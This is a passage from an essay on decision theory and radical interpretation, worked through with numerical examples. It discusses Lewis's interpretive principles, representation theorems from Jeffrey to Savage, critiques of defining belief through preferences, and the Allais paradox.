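Suppose she hears a forecast of dry weather, and that such forecasts are twice as likely on dry days as on rainy ones. On the first reading, the forecast halves her odds of rain from 4:1 to 2:1, a credence of about 0.67. Her expected loss without the umbrella is 0.67 × 2 = 1.33, so she still takes it. On the second reading, her odds fall from 1:4 to 1:8, a credence of about 0.11. Her expected loss without the umbrella is 0.11 × 8 = 0.89, so she leaves it at home. We can therefore tell from her choice after the forecast which credence she started with.

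The principle covers what she *would* do, so it applies even if she never hears a dry forecast. Elliott gives the example of Karl's fear of clowns, which consists partly in a disposition to run away from red noses and silly shoes. Karl has this disposition even if he never meets a clown.

Elliott thinks that many critics have missed this feature of the theory. The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi, for instance, describes interpretation as a vote. Ms Charity ranks the possible interpretations by how well they suit Karl's evidence, Ms Rationalisation ranks them by how well they suit his behaviour, and a third voter prefers natural contents. If the woman has only ever heard forecasts of rain, Ms Charity will consider only those forecasts, and Ms Rationalisation will consider only what the woman did. Neither will consider what the woman would have done after a dry forecast, which is the fact that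 separates the two readings. Elliott admits that the 1974 paper is easy to misunderstand in this way because it states two separate principles.

### Why fit is not enough

The calculation assumed that the woman treats the forecast as equally strong evidence on both readings. But how much a forecast means to her is itself part of P, so an interpreter has to work that out too. Suppose that on the first reading she thinks forecasters predict dry weather on 80 per cent of dry days and 40 per cent of rainy ones. On the second reading, let her think that they do so on 50 per cent of dry days and 40 per cent of rainy ones, so that a dry forecast tells her very little. Her expected loss from leaving the umbrella is then the same on both readings, whatever the forecast:

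| Forecast | First reading | Second reading |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 | 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 |
| Dry | 0.667 × 2 = 1.33 | 0.167 × 8 = 1.33 |
| Rain | 0.923 × 2 = 1.85 | 0.231 × 8 = 1.85 |

The same trick works for any evidence. Whatever she learns, her credence in rain on the second reading is a quarter of what it is on the first, and getting wet is four times as bad. To construct the second reading, we take every possible piece of evidence e, give "rain and e" a quarter of its credence on the first reading, and transfer the rest to "no rain and e", so that the credence in e stays the same. On both readings she conditionalises perfectly and maximises expected utility, and both predict the same choice about the umbrella whatever she learns. Ramsey's bet on rain might still distinguish the readings, if the prize is worth the same to her in any weather.

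The second reading does have the strange consequence that her credence in rain can never exceed 0.25, because its maximum on the first reading is 1. She could be getting soaked in the street and still think it was probably not raining.

Lewis added the principles of humanity to exclude interpretations of this sort. They create a presumption in favour of attitudes that would be reasonable for someone who has lived the life the person has lived. In the passages that Elliott collects, the presumption covers three things:

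- **Basic desires.** It would be unintelligible for someone to want a saucer of mud for its own sake, an example that Lewis took from Elizabeth Anscombe.
- **Credences before any evidence.** Some hypotheses are more plausible than others from the start, and an interpreter should not give people a prior on which a soaking is poor evidence of rain.
- **The contents of beliefs and desires.** These should not be gerrymandered. We should not suppose that someone wants a long life unless they were born on a Monday, and in that case wants a life that lasts an even number of weeks.

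The principles of humanity mainly break ties between interpretations that fit equally well, and they can be overridden. Lewis's remarks about perception also count against the strange interpretation of the woman, because part of what makes a state an experience of seeing rain is that it leads to a belief in rain.

A milder version of the second reading, in which the woman distrusts forecasts but believes her eyes, would be harder to exclude. Her distrust would be reasonable if her local forecasters were bad, so an interpreter would have to check how often they had been right. Lewis said little about humanity beyond a few examples, and those examples often will not settle which of two sensible interpretations is correct.

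Lewis accepted that some questions about a person's attitudes have no determinate answer. When no interpretation satisfies all the principles, several compromises may be equally good, and he suggested that the confused desires of a compulsive thief might be an example. But he refused to believe that two different interpretations could both satisfy the principles perfectly. If anyone proved that they could, he wrote, the proof would show only that we had not yet found all the principles. This position, which he rightly called a credo, protects the theory from counterexamples by leaving the list of principles open.

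### The defective calculator

Near-enough rationality allows for occasional lapses. A harder case is someone in whom a mental state *never* has its usual effects. Lewis (1983), in *Philosophical Papers*, admitted that he had not provided for such people because he had considered Karl in isolation.

He illustrated the correction with a pocket calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. In this model, a certain hardware state is the state of having the number 6099241494 in register 17, because of what that state does in 58Cs generally. In a defective 58C, the same hardware state might have different effects. If we had only that calculator to go on, we would have no reason to connect the state with the number. But we would still say that the defective calculator has 6099241494 in register 17, because that is what being in this hardware state means for a 58C.

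Lewis treated people in the same way. An interpreter should look for the scheme that works best overall for Karl's kind, considering both how its members are and how they might have been, and then apply it to Karl. So Karl may believe that he is a fool, even if nothing he does suggests that he does, because he is in the brain state that plays the role of this belief in other people.

Suppose that after a brain injury a woman hears that it will rain, picks up her umbrella and always puts it down again at the door. On Lewis's theory, if she is in the states that lead other people to carry umbrellas to stay dry, she wants to stay dry too, and a malfunction stops her from acting on that desire. If we considered her alone, the interpretation that fits best might instead be that she enjoys getting wet.

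Lewis insisted that exceptions must be rare, because a state that seldom played the part of a belief in anyone would not be a belief. It may be unclear which kind Karl belongs to, and if different choices of kind lead to different interpretations, his attitudes are to that extent indeterminate. Lewis allowed that human brains might differ so much that the relevant kind contains only Karl and the ways Karl might have been, in which case correcting for exceptions would make little difference.

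The theory also makes Karl's beliefs depend partly on what happens in other people's heads. Lewis knew this was counterintuitive, but he thought a theory like his could avoid it only by ruling out exceptions altogether. Smithies and colleagues think he should have given up defining mental states by their causes and effects. They begin with the Capgras delusion, in which someone is convinced that an impostor has replaced a spouse or other relative. They concede that actual delusions do not refute Lewis, because deluded people still reason to some extent. For example, one patient who believed he was dead concluded from the heat in South Africa that he must be in hell.

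But some Capgras patients live calmly with the supposed impostor, and their belief has few of its usual effects except that they sincerely assert it. Smithies and colleagues imagine a patient who lacks even that effect and has only a feeling of conviction. They think this person still has a belief. They then extend the case to all of the person's beliefs, and then to a whole species whose convictions have no sensible connection with evidence, reasoning, action or speech. Lewis would have to say that these creatures believe nothing, since the species has no normal members to set the standard.

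The argument depends on the claim that a feeling of conviction is enough for belief. Smithies and colleagues support this claim by citing the weight we give to what Capgras patients sincerely assert, but the imagined creatures make no sincere assertions, so this support doesn't apply to them. The only remaining support is the idea that the creatures would know their own convictions by introspection. A reader who finds this persuasive will reject Lewis's definition of belief. An interpreter with only the physical facts would have no more reason to attribute one belief to such a creature than another.

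### Does the theory make Karl too rational?

In *Representation and Rationality*, Buchanan and Dogramaci argue against a view they attribute to Lewis, that Karl's attitudes are whichever ones make him as rational as possible, both epistemically, given his evidence, and practically, given how he is disposed to act. Their objection is a dilemma about whether a person's evidence always allows exactly one rational credence in each proposition.

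If it does, an interpreter who maximises rationality will assign Karl exactly those credences. The interpreter can then assign him whatever desires make his actions best given his beliefs. Karl turns out to be perfectly rational, and so does everyone else, which is absurd. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self* contains a similar complaint, that Karl will confirm the principles of Charity and Rationalization whatever he does.

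Elliott replies that Lewis never told interpreters to maximise rationality. Lewis warned against portraying people as more rational than they are, and on his theory the best interpretation is the one closest to everyday psychology, which includes ordinary human error. The passages Elliott cites support this. But the reply does not answer the charge that suitable desires are always available, which would be a problem even for an interpreter who tried not to overstate people's rationality.

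The umbrella example shows that desires that stay the same cannot always explain what someone does. Suppose the woman's credence in rain is 0.67 after a dry forecast and 0.92 after a forecast of rain, and she takes the umbrella after the *dry* forecast but leaves it after the forecast of rain. Getting wet must have a disutility of more than 1.5 to explain why she takes it, and less than about 1.08 to explain why she leaves it. No number meets both conditions, so her behaviour does not fit a steady dislike of getting wet.

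An interpreter determined to see her as rational could still say that she minds getting wet much more when the forecast was dry, perhaps because she hates being misled. One desire like that is intelligible. But if every lapse needs its own special desire, the interpreter ends up with the gerrymandered desires that the principles of humanity count against, and it is better to accept that she makes some mistakes. Buchanan and Dogramaci argue that few desires, if any, are irrational in themselves, so odd desires would hardly lower Karl's score. But Lewis used "irrational" very broadly, to include desires that common sense finds too peculiar to attribute without special evidence.

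So this half of the dilemma fails against the theory Lewis actually held, but it exposes a gap in that theory. Lewis never explained how many odd desires an interpreter should accept to avoid attributing one mistake. Elliott thinks he was right not to try, since everyday psychology is imprecise. That may be a good defence of the definition of belief, but it doesn't help someone decide whether the woman forgot her umbrella or had a reason to leave it.

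In the other half of the dilemma, Buchanan and Dogramaci suppose that evidence sometimes allows more than one rational credence. They imagine two possible Karls who have each found a couple of green emeralds in a quarry. Bold Karl is pretty sure the next one will be green, cautious Karl is less sure, and both credences are reasonable. Both go looking for the next emerald, bold Karl because he wants a green stone and cautious Karl partly because he also loves blue stones and thinks this one might be blue. Buchanan and Dogramaci think the two could be alike in everything they do or would do. If so, neither their evidence nor their actions can make it true that one is bold and the other cautious.

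Elliott does not discuss this case, but the principle of fit offers a partial answer, because it covers what the two men would do after further evidence. Suppose a dealer offers each of them £100 if the next stone is green and nothing if it is blue, or £75 to stop digging. Let the bold man's credence in green be 0.9 and the cautious man's 0.6, and suppose they now care only about the money and value it in proportion to its amount. The bold man expects £90 from digging and carries on, while the cautious man expects £60 and takes the £75.

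Buchanan and Dogramaci would object to bringing in the dealer. They do not let an interpreter appeal to what Karl would do if he believed that green emeralds were valuable, because that presupposes facts about belief, which the theory is supposed to explain. But they do let the interpreter consider what Karl would do if he saw an ice cream, and he could also see and hear a dealer's offer. A better reply for them is to attribute to the cautious man some further desire that keeps him digging. The interpreter then has to check that this desire fits everything else the man would do, since U must stay the same throughout. Whether such adjustments can always succeed depends on how much we can learn from all of a person's choices taken together.

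If the two men matched in every situation, Lewis could still distinguish them by their brain states, as long as those states had different effects in most other people. Otherwise, he would have to say that there is no fact about which man is bold. Buchanan and Dogramaci think that there would be a fact, and that the link between rationality and belief is only contingent. On their view, we have to discover the physical basis of a belief empirically, and a person could have beliefs and desires far less rational than others that fit the same evidence and actions.

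## Karla: whether choices alone can fix what someone believes and wants

The bold man and the cautious man in the quarry looked alike until a dealer made them an offer. So how much could an interpreter learn from *every* choice a person would make? Representation theorems seem to give the best answer we could hope for, since they derive both credences and utilities from preferences.

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson (2021) argue in *Radical interpretation and decision theory* that no existing theorem lets a radical interpreter work out what someone believes and wants from their choices alone. Their Karla is in the same position as Lewis's Karl. They think Lewis and Davidson both needed such a theorem as a starting point. Lewis also had the Principle of Charity, but to apply it we would have to judge whether Karla has learned sensibly from her evidence, and we can't do that until we know what her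 evidence was and how likely she thought things beforehand.

According to Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, every theorem has at least one of three faults. It leaves open which of two things Karla thinks more likely (underdetermination), it applies only to people whose preferences satisfy conditions that nobody's preferences satisfy (inapplicability), or it needs information that we can't get from the physical facts (inaccessibility). They assume throughout that there is a fact about what Karla believes, which an interpretation can get wrong.

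### Her sister or the rain

Lewis and Davidson both admired the decision theory that Richard Jeffrey published in 1965 and the theorem that Ethan Bolker proved for it. In Jeffrey's theory, people can have preferences about anything that might be true, such as the weather, as well as about acts. Preferring one proposition to another roughly means preferring the news that the first is true to the news that the second is true. The value of a piece of news is the average utility of the ways it could be true, weighted by how likely each is given the news.

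Suppose that Karla's sister may visit at the weekend, and that it may rain. If her sister comes they will sit and talk, and the weather won't matter. If she doesn't, Karla will be alone, which is worse in the rain. Here are two sets of credences and utilities for her:

| | Original credence | Original utility | Altered credence | Altered utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit, rain | 0.2 | 1 | 0.3 | 2/3 |
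| Visit, no rain | 0.2 | 1 | 0.3 | 2/3 |
| No visit, rain | 0.3 | −1 | 0.15 | −2 |
| No visit, no rain | 0.3 | −1/3 | 0.25 | −0.4 |

We get the altered numbers by multiplying each credence by 1 + U/2, where U is the original utility, and dividing each utility by the same factor. For a wet weekend alone the factor is 1/2, so the credence halves and the utility doubles from −1 to −2. The new credences still add up to 1. But Karla's credence in a visit has risen from 0.4 to 0.6, while her credence in rain has fallen from 0.5 to 0.45, so she now thinks a visit is more likely than rain, reversing her original ranking.

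Her preferences have not changed. For example, the news that it will rain originally had the value (0.2 × 1 − 0.3 × 1) ÷ 0.5 = −0.2, and now has the value (0.3 × 2/3 − 0.15 × 2) ÷ 0.45 = −0.22. The sum in brackets is −0.1 both times, because each credence is multiplied by the same number that its utility is divided by. Only the credence we divide the sum by is different. If a piece of news had the value V, its credence is multiplied by 1 + V/2, so its new value is V ÷ (1 + V/2). Within the range of Karla's utilities, this formula always gives a higher number for a higher V, so she ranks every piece of news about the weekend exactly as she did before.

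The choice of 1/2 was arbitrary. Any multiplier of U between −1 and 1 keeps all the credences positive and leaves the preferences unchanged, so Karla's credence in a visit could be anything from just above 0 to just below 0.8. The trick would fail if her utilities had neither an upper nor a lower limit, since any multiplier except 0 would then make some credence negative. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson doubt that people have unlimited utilities, and they find it hard to see why anyone should need them in order to have beliefs.

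We also can't separate the two assignments by watching how Karla responds to evidence, as Lewis's principle of fit calls for. If she conditionalises on E, the value she then gives any other news equals the value she previously gave that news together with E. The formula applies to this value too, so the two assignments imply the same preferences whatever she learns.

In Ramsey's bet, we offer Karla a prize and let her choose whether to win it if her sister comes or if it rains. Suppose that on the original assignment the prize adds 0.5 to her utility whatever else happens. She then bets on rain. The altered assignment predicts the same choice, but only if the prize is worth 1.33 to her on a wet weekend alone and 0.19 on a wet weekend with her sister. She must also take her own acceptance of the bet as a sign of rain, which raises her credence in rain from 0.45 to about 0.51. That would be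 a peculiar thing for her to think, but we exclude it by making an assumption about her mind, not by observing her choices.

In Davidson's version, the problem also affects what Karla's words mean. He wanted to find out what her sentences mean as well as what she believes, so he replaced Jeffrey's propositions with sentences that the interpreter does not yet understand. From her choices between sentences, the interpreter would first identify her expression for "not both", which is enough to define "and", "or" and "not", and then work out which sentences she holds true. Suppose she holds a sentence true when her credence in it is above one half. Then she holds true the sentence that in fact means "my sister will visit" on the altered assignment but not on the original one. The interpreter looks for the translation that makes as many as possible of the sentences she holds true actually true,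 so he may translate her words differently depending on which assignment he uses.

### What Savage asks of Karla

Savage's theorem does yield a single set of credences, but it requires Karla to have many more preferences. Savage represented an act by the outcome it would have in each possible state of the world. If Karla goes to the coast, she gets a soaking if it rains and a swim in the sunshine if it doesn't. As Elliott (2017) explains in *Probabilism, Representation Theorems, and Whether Deliberation Crowds Out Prediction*, Savage then counted every way of assigning an outcome to each state as an act. With two states (rain or no rain) and three outcomes (a soaking, a swim in the sunshine or a quiet day indoors), the theorem requires Karla to have preferences among nine acts, including one that gives her a swim in the sunshine even if it rains.

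A constant act has the same outcome in every state. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson imagine that Karla thinks a meteorite might soon kill everyone. Savage's theorem then requires her to have preferences about an act that has the same outcome whether the meteorite strikes or humanity survives for another 200,000 years. Haim Gaifman and Yang Liu showed in 2018 that two constant acts are enough for a similar theorem, but even two are hard to find if Karla takes the meteorite seriously. We could never observe her choosing such an act. And if the theorem's conditions define what it is to have beliefs, she can have beliefs only if she has preferences about things she considers impossible.

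According to Elliott (2021), in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, how serious this objection is depends on how many things Karla cares about. Savage's acts only need to be possible, not available to her now. If she distinguished just two or three outcomes, there might well be, for each one, a possible act that guaranteed it. But most people care about a great many things, so the objection holds for them.

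Savage also assumed that the theorist knows how Karla divides up the world. The theorist lists the states and outcomes, and nothing in Karla's movements shows that she thinks of her situation in the same terms. She must also consider the states independent of what she does. This requirement would settle the case of her sister, because it excludes an interpretation on which betting on rain is a sign of rain. But Hattiangadi and Stefánsson object that whether Karla considers two things independent is one of the facts we were trying to discover. Because Savage separates states from outcomes, his framework also cannot give the same proposition both a credence and a utility, which it would need to do if Karla both expects sunshine and wants it.

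### Two additions to Jeffrey's theory

James Joyce and Richard Bradley each found a way to make Jeffrey's credences unique without Savage's impossible acts, though neither was trying to help a radical interpreter.

Joyce's theorem (1999) uses facts about which of two propositions Karla is more confident of, as well as facts about her preferences. If we know that she is more confident of rain than of a visit, we can reject the altered assignment. We can't yet reject one that uses a multiplier of 0.1 instead of 1/2, since this gives credences of 0.49 in rain and 0.44 in a visit, but with enough comparisons only one assignment remains. However, Joyce takes these comparisons as given and denies that we can derive them from preferences, and if we already knew them, we would need the theorem much less.

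Bradley (1998) instead added preferences about conditionals. In his example, you might prefer learning "if there is chicken for dinner, there will be white wine" to learning "if there is beef, there will be beer". Hattiangadi and Stefánsson reply that no choice could reveal such a preference. If we offer Karla chicken with white wine or beef with beer, she chooses between two dinners rather than two conditionals.

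This may be too quick, because Karla could give the waiter one instruction or the other before the kitchen has decided on a dish. But we could count her instruction as a choice between Bradley's conditionals only if we knew that she understood it that way. Davidson's method can't show this, because it can identify only connectives for which the truth of the whole sentence depends solely on the truth of its parts, and Bradley's "if" is not one of them.

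Prospect theory fits people's actual choices better than expected-utility theory does, but in its original form it derives "decision weights" from choices, and the same weights are compatible with many different credences. It also supposes that people simplify a problem before they choose. Someone interpreting Karla from scratch cannot ask her how she understood the problem, as psychologists can ask their subjects.

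### The same choices under a different rule

The credences that Savage's theorem assigns to Karla are unique only if we assume that she maximises expected utility and that her credences obey the laws of probability. In 2000 the philosopher Lyle Zynda pointed out that, without these assumptions, a different belief function combined with a different rule of choice fits the same preferences.

In *Rejecting Representationalism*, Meacham and Weisberg replace each credence p with a new strength of belief, b = 1/(1 − p) − 2. In the mushroom example, the credence of 0.8 in a paddy straw becomes 3, and the credence of 0.2 in a death cap becomes −0.75. These numbers break the laws of probability. But if Karla weights each utility by 1 − 1/(b + 2), her weights are again 0.8 and 0.2, so she still leaves the mushroom alone.

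Zynda thought two such functions describe the same state of mind on different scales. On his view, the only real facts about Karla's beliefs are those that all these descriptions share, such as that she thinks a paddy straw is more likely than a death cap.

Meacham and Weisberg think this discards too much. If Zynda is right, it makes no sense to say that Karla thinks one thing *much* more likely than another, or that she is more confident of it than her neighbour. Yet such differences seem to explain how people behave. You would hardly need to deliberate about whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien, but you would need longer to choose between Bush being an alien and Dick Cheney being one. An interpreter could observe this hesitation, but the theorems leave it out because they use only people's preferences.

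Meacham and Weisberg also object more generally to defining credence and utility by a theorem. They imagine that Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility and then exchanges all his credences and utilities for Moriarty's, while keeping his old preferences. The theorem will assign him the same credences and utilities as before, although his actual ones are now Moriarty's. They think beliefs have too many connections with perception, memory, fear and anger for preferences to settle everything about them.

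This example will not persuade anyone who thinks that having certain beliefs partly consists in having certain preferences, since they will deny that Holmes could change in this way. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson point out that Lewis and Davidson held a view of this kind. Lewis and Davidson did not need the theorem alone to show that Karla has the credences it assigns.

A defender of the definition can also weaken it. She might claim only that if someone's preferences met the conditions, the theorem would describe his mind correctly. Meacham and Weisberg compare this with the claim that if we were perfect utilitarians, we would have no bodily desires. We have no evidence for or against such a claim, because we have never met anyone who meets its condition. Or she might treat "credence" as a new technical term for whatever number the theorem assigns. Nobody can refute a stipulation, but she would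 then have to explain why people who want to know about belief should be interested in credences.

### Coffee on Monday, tea on Tuesday

Lewis regarded decision theory as a systematic version of everyday psychology, in which a credence is a belief described more precisely. Thoma (2021) argues in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* that he was wrong.

In Karla's example, she chose coffee one morning and tea the next, though both were available each time. Her flatmate can easily explain that she prefers the taste of coffee but had an important meeting on the second day and wanted to stay calm. Representing her choices with a utility function is harder. If the outcomes are just "coffee" and "tea", she preferred coffee to tea and then tea to coffee. She wasn't indifferent, because she would have made the same choices even if her flatmate had mislaid the drink she wanted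 and she had to look for it. To find a consistent preference, he has to describe the outcomes in more detail, including the caffeine and the meeting. To cover other mornings as well, he may have to include how much milk is left, whether she is late and whether there is a tea drinker in the kitchen whom she wants to impress.

The everyday explanation is a liking for the taste of coffee and a wish to stay calm, whereas the decision-theoretic one is a preference between two long descriptions of a morning. Thoma doubts that people usually have such preferences. Someone might drink coffee every day out of liking and habit, and stop to think only when something unusual comes up, such as a meeting. She chooses for good reasons, and her choices may be consistent, even though she has never compared the mornings as wholes. Even if she had compared them and preferred the whole tea morning, citing that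 preference would not explain much, because we still would not know what she liked about it.

Thoma therefore recommends the behaviourist reading, which is still common in economics. On this reading, "she prefers tea" means that she chooses tea or would choose it, and utilities and probabilities are a compact record of such choices. This makes the theory more general, because researchers can apply it to rats and pigeons, as they have done successfully, without deciding what goes on in the animals' minds. The realist reading, which takes utility to measure strength of desire, is meant to explain choices as well as record them. But Thoma thinks it faces the same difficulty, because the outcomes would still have to be long descriptions.

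For a behaviourist, the original and altered assignments record Karla's preferences equally well, and there is nothing more to find out. A realist thinks it is a further question whether Karla really considers rain more likely than a visit. The behaviourist avoids underdetermination only by giving up the interpreter's question, which is why Hattiangadi and Stefánsson set the behaviourist reading aside. Even a behaviourist must attribute some beliefs. Thoma concedes that the outcomes must match what the person believes about her options, since someone who drinks tea believing it is coffee has not shown a preference for tea.

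Lewis has a partial answer to Thoma. He assigned credences and utilities to a person's total state, and in a passage Elliott quotes, he left open whether that state divides into separate beliefs and desires. The utility of a morning does not have to correspond to a judgement anyone has formed about it. But Thoma's point about explanation still holds. We understand why Karla drank the tea when we hear about her nerves, and we can't learn about them from a table of utilities for whole mornings unless we look for the pattern.

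### Whether Lewis needed a theorem

Elliott thinks Hattiangadi and Stefánsson have refuted a position that Lewis never held. The theorems inspired Lewis, but he did not claim that we could infer Karl's preferences from his behaviour, or that those preferences would then determine everything else.

Elliott distinguishes what a decision theory requires of preferences from what a theorem about it requires. To fit Jeffrey's theory, Karla only needs preferences that some credences and utilities would produce. Bolker's proof needs much more, including infinitely many propositions that she can divide without end. Her weekend example has just four basic possibilities, so it violates the theorem's conditions, but it still fits the theory. The extra conditions are there to make the proof work, and someone who defines belief by everyday psychology has no reason to impose them on Karla.

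He also objects to inferring preferences from choices. Karl is cycling along a path when he sees another cyclist coming towards him in the same lane. He would most like to change lanes, next to carry on and let the other man move, and least of all to stop. To find out whether he prefers carrying on to stopping, we might ask what he would do if he couldn't change lanes. But Karl would have to discover that he couldn't, and he might conclude that the other cyclist couldn't either. In that case he would stop, although he now prefers carrying on. Taking away an option can change what someone believes, so the choice he would then make may not show what he prefers now.

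Lewis avoided this mistake by asking how Karl would behave if he had had different *evidence*. But Elliott argues that we can learn even less about preferences from facts of this kind. Whatever evidence Karl has, we see only the option he then likes best, not how he ranks the rest. To learn his second choice, we would have to give him evidence that ruled out the first and had no other effect on his beliefs, and sensory evidence hardly ever does that.

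The philosopher Robert Williams gives an example of how little we can learn from choices. Someone might always be certain that the only thing she can do is what she in fact does. She always takes her best option, since she thinks she has no other, so her behaviour is compatible with any desires at all. Elliott agrees that the Rationalization Principle cannot exclude this interpretation by itself. But nobody with a normal life and reasonable starting beliefs would end up so fatalistic, and that counts against the interpretation. We can look for the beliefs, desires and options that together make the best sense of her, so we don't have to discover her options or her evidence first.

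So Elliott accepts that choices underdetermine belief and desire, and denies that this is a problem for Lewis. The principles of humanity have to settle what choices leave open, and in Karla's case they do help. If her sister has come on four of the last ten weekends, and Karla remembers this, a credence of 0.4 in a visit is more reasonable than one of 0.6. The principles also count against interpreting her as thinking that betting on rain is a sign of rain.

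They won't exclude every alternative. With a multiplier of 0.05, Karla's credences are 0.42 in a visit and 0.495 in rain, which are about as reasonable as the original ones. Lewis could plausibly say that there is no fact about which of these assignments is right, because real people's credences are probably not so exact. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson accept this indeterminacy when a person's beliefs really are vague. Their objection is most serious when Karla has a definite opinion about which of two propositions is more likely, but two reasonable interpretations disagree about which one she favours. Neither side has shown how often that happens.

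### A theorem for people who make mistakes

Elliott, in *A Representation Theorem for Frequently Irrational Agents*, nevertheless thinks it worth finding out how much we can learn from preferences, and he proves a theorem with weaker assumptions. Its conditions apply to only part of Karla's preferences, and she has to maximise expected utility only for a limited class of gambles. She can choose as badly as she likes elsewhere. The credences the theorem assigns her need not obey the laws of probability.

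Ramsey's method, on which the theorem builds, helps show how this is possible. Suppose that a prize has utility 1 for Karla and winning nothing has utility 0. If she is indifferent between an outcome with utility 0.3 and a gamble that wins the prize if it snows in London, her credence in snow in London is 0.3. If the same gamble on snow in *England* is worth only 0.2 to her, her credence in that is 0.2. She has overlooked that snow in London is snow in England. The standard theorems would have to exclude her, but Elliott's allows someone to be less confident of a claim than of another claim that entails it.

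This is a good reply to the objection that only an ideally rational being could satisfy a theorem's conditions. *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability* (2023) has the same aim and presents another theorem for partly irrational people. It also makes weak assumptions about rationality and uses observable preferences to define or measure credences.

Elliott's theorem does not cover most of Karla's preferences, so it is less useful for predicting her choices in general. It also starts from preferences as states of mind, which he does not think we can reduce to choices, so it would not be enough for an interpreter who has only the physical facts. And he does not believe that preferences alone make it true that Karla has her credences, because that would ignore how credences respond to perception and reasoning. Her preferences do not straightforwardly reveal even some simple facts about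 her beliefs, such as which propositions she has any credence in at all.

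## The Allais choices: new description, new rule or mistake

Elliott's theorem allows Karla to choose badly, but an interpreter can't use it to identify her bad choices. The best-known example of this problem is a pair of choices that the French economist Maurice Allais devised in 1952. Many people make the two choices in a way that no utilities for money can fit. These people may care about something besides money, follow a different rule, or have made a mistake.

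### Two choices about a million dollars

Allais stated his choices in hundreds of millions of francs. In the usual dollar version, the first choice is between:

- A: $1 million for certain;
- B: a 0.89 chance of $1 million, a 0.10 chance of $5 million and a 0.01 chance of nothing.

The second is between:

- C: a 0.11 chance of $1 million, and otherwise nothing;
- D: a 0.10 chance of $5 million, and otherwise nothing.

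The common answers are A and D. *The effects of losses and event splitting on the Allais paradox* calls the pattern robust, at least for large gains presented in the standard way. Leonard Savage gave these answers when he first saw the choices. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020) quote his explanation in *Savage’s response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*. In the first choice, the chance of a very large fortune instead of a large one did not seem to him worth even a small risk of getting nothing. In the second, the chances of winning were nearly equal, so the bigger prize looked better to him.

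Write u(0), u(1) and u(5) for the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. If someone who maximises expected utility prefers A to B, then

u(1) > 0.89 u(1) + 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0),

and subtracting 0.89 u(1) from both sides gives

0.11 u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0).

If she also prefers D to C, then

0.10 u(5) + 0.90 u(0) > 0.11 u(1) + 0.89 u(0),

and subtracting 0.89 u(0) gives

0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.11 u(1).

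The second and fourth lines contradict each other for any three utilities, so the contradiction remains even though a fifth million is worth less to most people than the first.

### The condition that the answers break

Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, traces the conflict to a condition called independence. If you prefer one lottery to another, independence requires you to keep that preference when we mix both with the same third lottery in the same proportion. The answers are not circular, so they do not violate transitivity.

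Each gamble can be described as having two stages. With a chance of 0.11 you go on to a second stage, where you get either $1 million for certain or a lottery with a 10/11 chance of $5 million, depending on which gamble you chose. With a chance of 0.89 you get a consolation prize. If the consolation prize is $1 million, the two gambles are A and B. If it is nothing, they are C and D. The consolation prize is the same for both gambles in a pair, so by independence it should not affect your choice. Anyone who prefers the certain million at the second stage should choose A and C, and anyone who prefers the lottery should choose B and D.

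Mongin points out that this argument also assumes that a two-stage lottery is the same option as a one-stage lottery with the same overall chances. Early theorists mostly built this assumption into their mathematics. Someone who cares how many stages a lottery has could give the common answers without violating independence. Counting the stages as part of the option is one way to redescribe the choices, although few people defend the common answers this way.

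From here on, assume that winning nothing has utility 0, winning $1 million has utility 1 and winning $5 million has utility 2. The expected utilities are then 1 for A, 1.09 for B, 0.11 for C and 0.20 for D. A maximiser would choose B and D, so the choice that needs explaining is A.

An interpreter might first ask whether the person believes the stated chances. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* reports evidence that people's credences often fail to match chances they have only been told, and match better when people have seen the frequencies. If she suspects that B's chance of leaving her with nothing is really above 10 per cent, with the extra risk coming out of the 0.89 chance of a million, then A is her best option. But we can rule out this explanation by settling all four gambles with one draw from a hundred numbered tickets. The algebra above then works with whatever credences she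 gives the tickets in place of the stated chances, and A and D still conflict.

### Nothing, after refusing a sure million

A more natural explanation is that ending up with nothing is worse under B than under D, because she will always know that she could have had a million dollars for certain. If the utility of getting nothing under B is x, the expected utility of B is 0.89 + 0.20 + 0.01x, which is below 1 if x is below −9. The second choice involves no certain million, so she still prefers D, and both answers now maximise expected utility.

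The utility of −9, which seems extravagant when a million dollars adds only 1, depends on how much she wants the $5 million. If the utility of $5 million is v, she prefers D to C when v is above 1.1, and A to B when x is below 11 − 10v. If v is 1.2, x only has to be below −1. An interpreter therefore has to measure v before deciding whether the regret is believable. The holiday method from the start of this report would be a poor way to measure v, because it compares a lottery with a certain outcome and may produce the same regret. Davidson and his colleagues mostly offered their students two gambles instead, for a similar reason.

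James Joyce's rule for describing outcomes, which Thoma discusses, suggests that it is necessary to describe the outcomes in this way. If someone would strictly prefer an outcome with some circumstance to the same outcome without it, the description has to mention that circumstance. So if she minds having refused a million, "nothing" is an incomplete description of what she gets.

Redescription can make any pair of answers fit the rule, just as it can remove any cycle from a person's preferences. Broome's limit on distinguishing outcomes is meant to prevent this by requiring a rational person to give two outcomes the same utility, even if we describe them separately, when it would be irrational to prefer one to the other. Suppose someone defends her answers by giving a lower utility to "nothing, after choosing the gamble printed on the left". It is hard to see what could justify that preference,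 so she still breaks the rule. Regret seems different, because years of thinking about a lost million are bad for a person and it is reasonable to want to avoid them.

With this limit, people can break the rule again, but whether they do depends on a view about what it is rational to care about. Thoma reports that several authors conclude that the conditions of decision theory cannot serve as a theory of practical rationality without such a view. This is a problem for anyone who hoped the theory would be neutral about people's ends.

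Broome's limit is also not quite what an interpreter needs. A superstitious gambler might really dread the gamble on the left, and if she does, we should attribute that dread to her even if it is silly. Conversely, a preference might be reasonable but not one the person holds. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives an example in which 1,000 people are in danger and an act would save 600 of them. People favour the act more when they hear about 600 survivors than when they hear about 400 deaths. We could say that they value choosing options described in terms of survivors, but most of them would deny that they care about the wording. For regret, an interpreter needs to know whether this particular person would say, on reflection, that it mattered to her, and whether it shows up in her other choices.

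### A rule for cautious people

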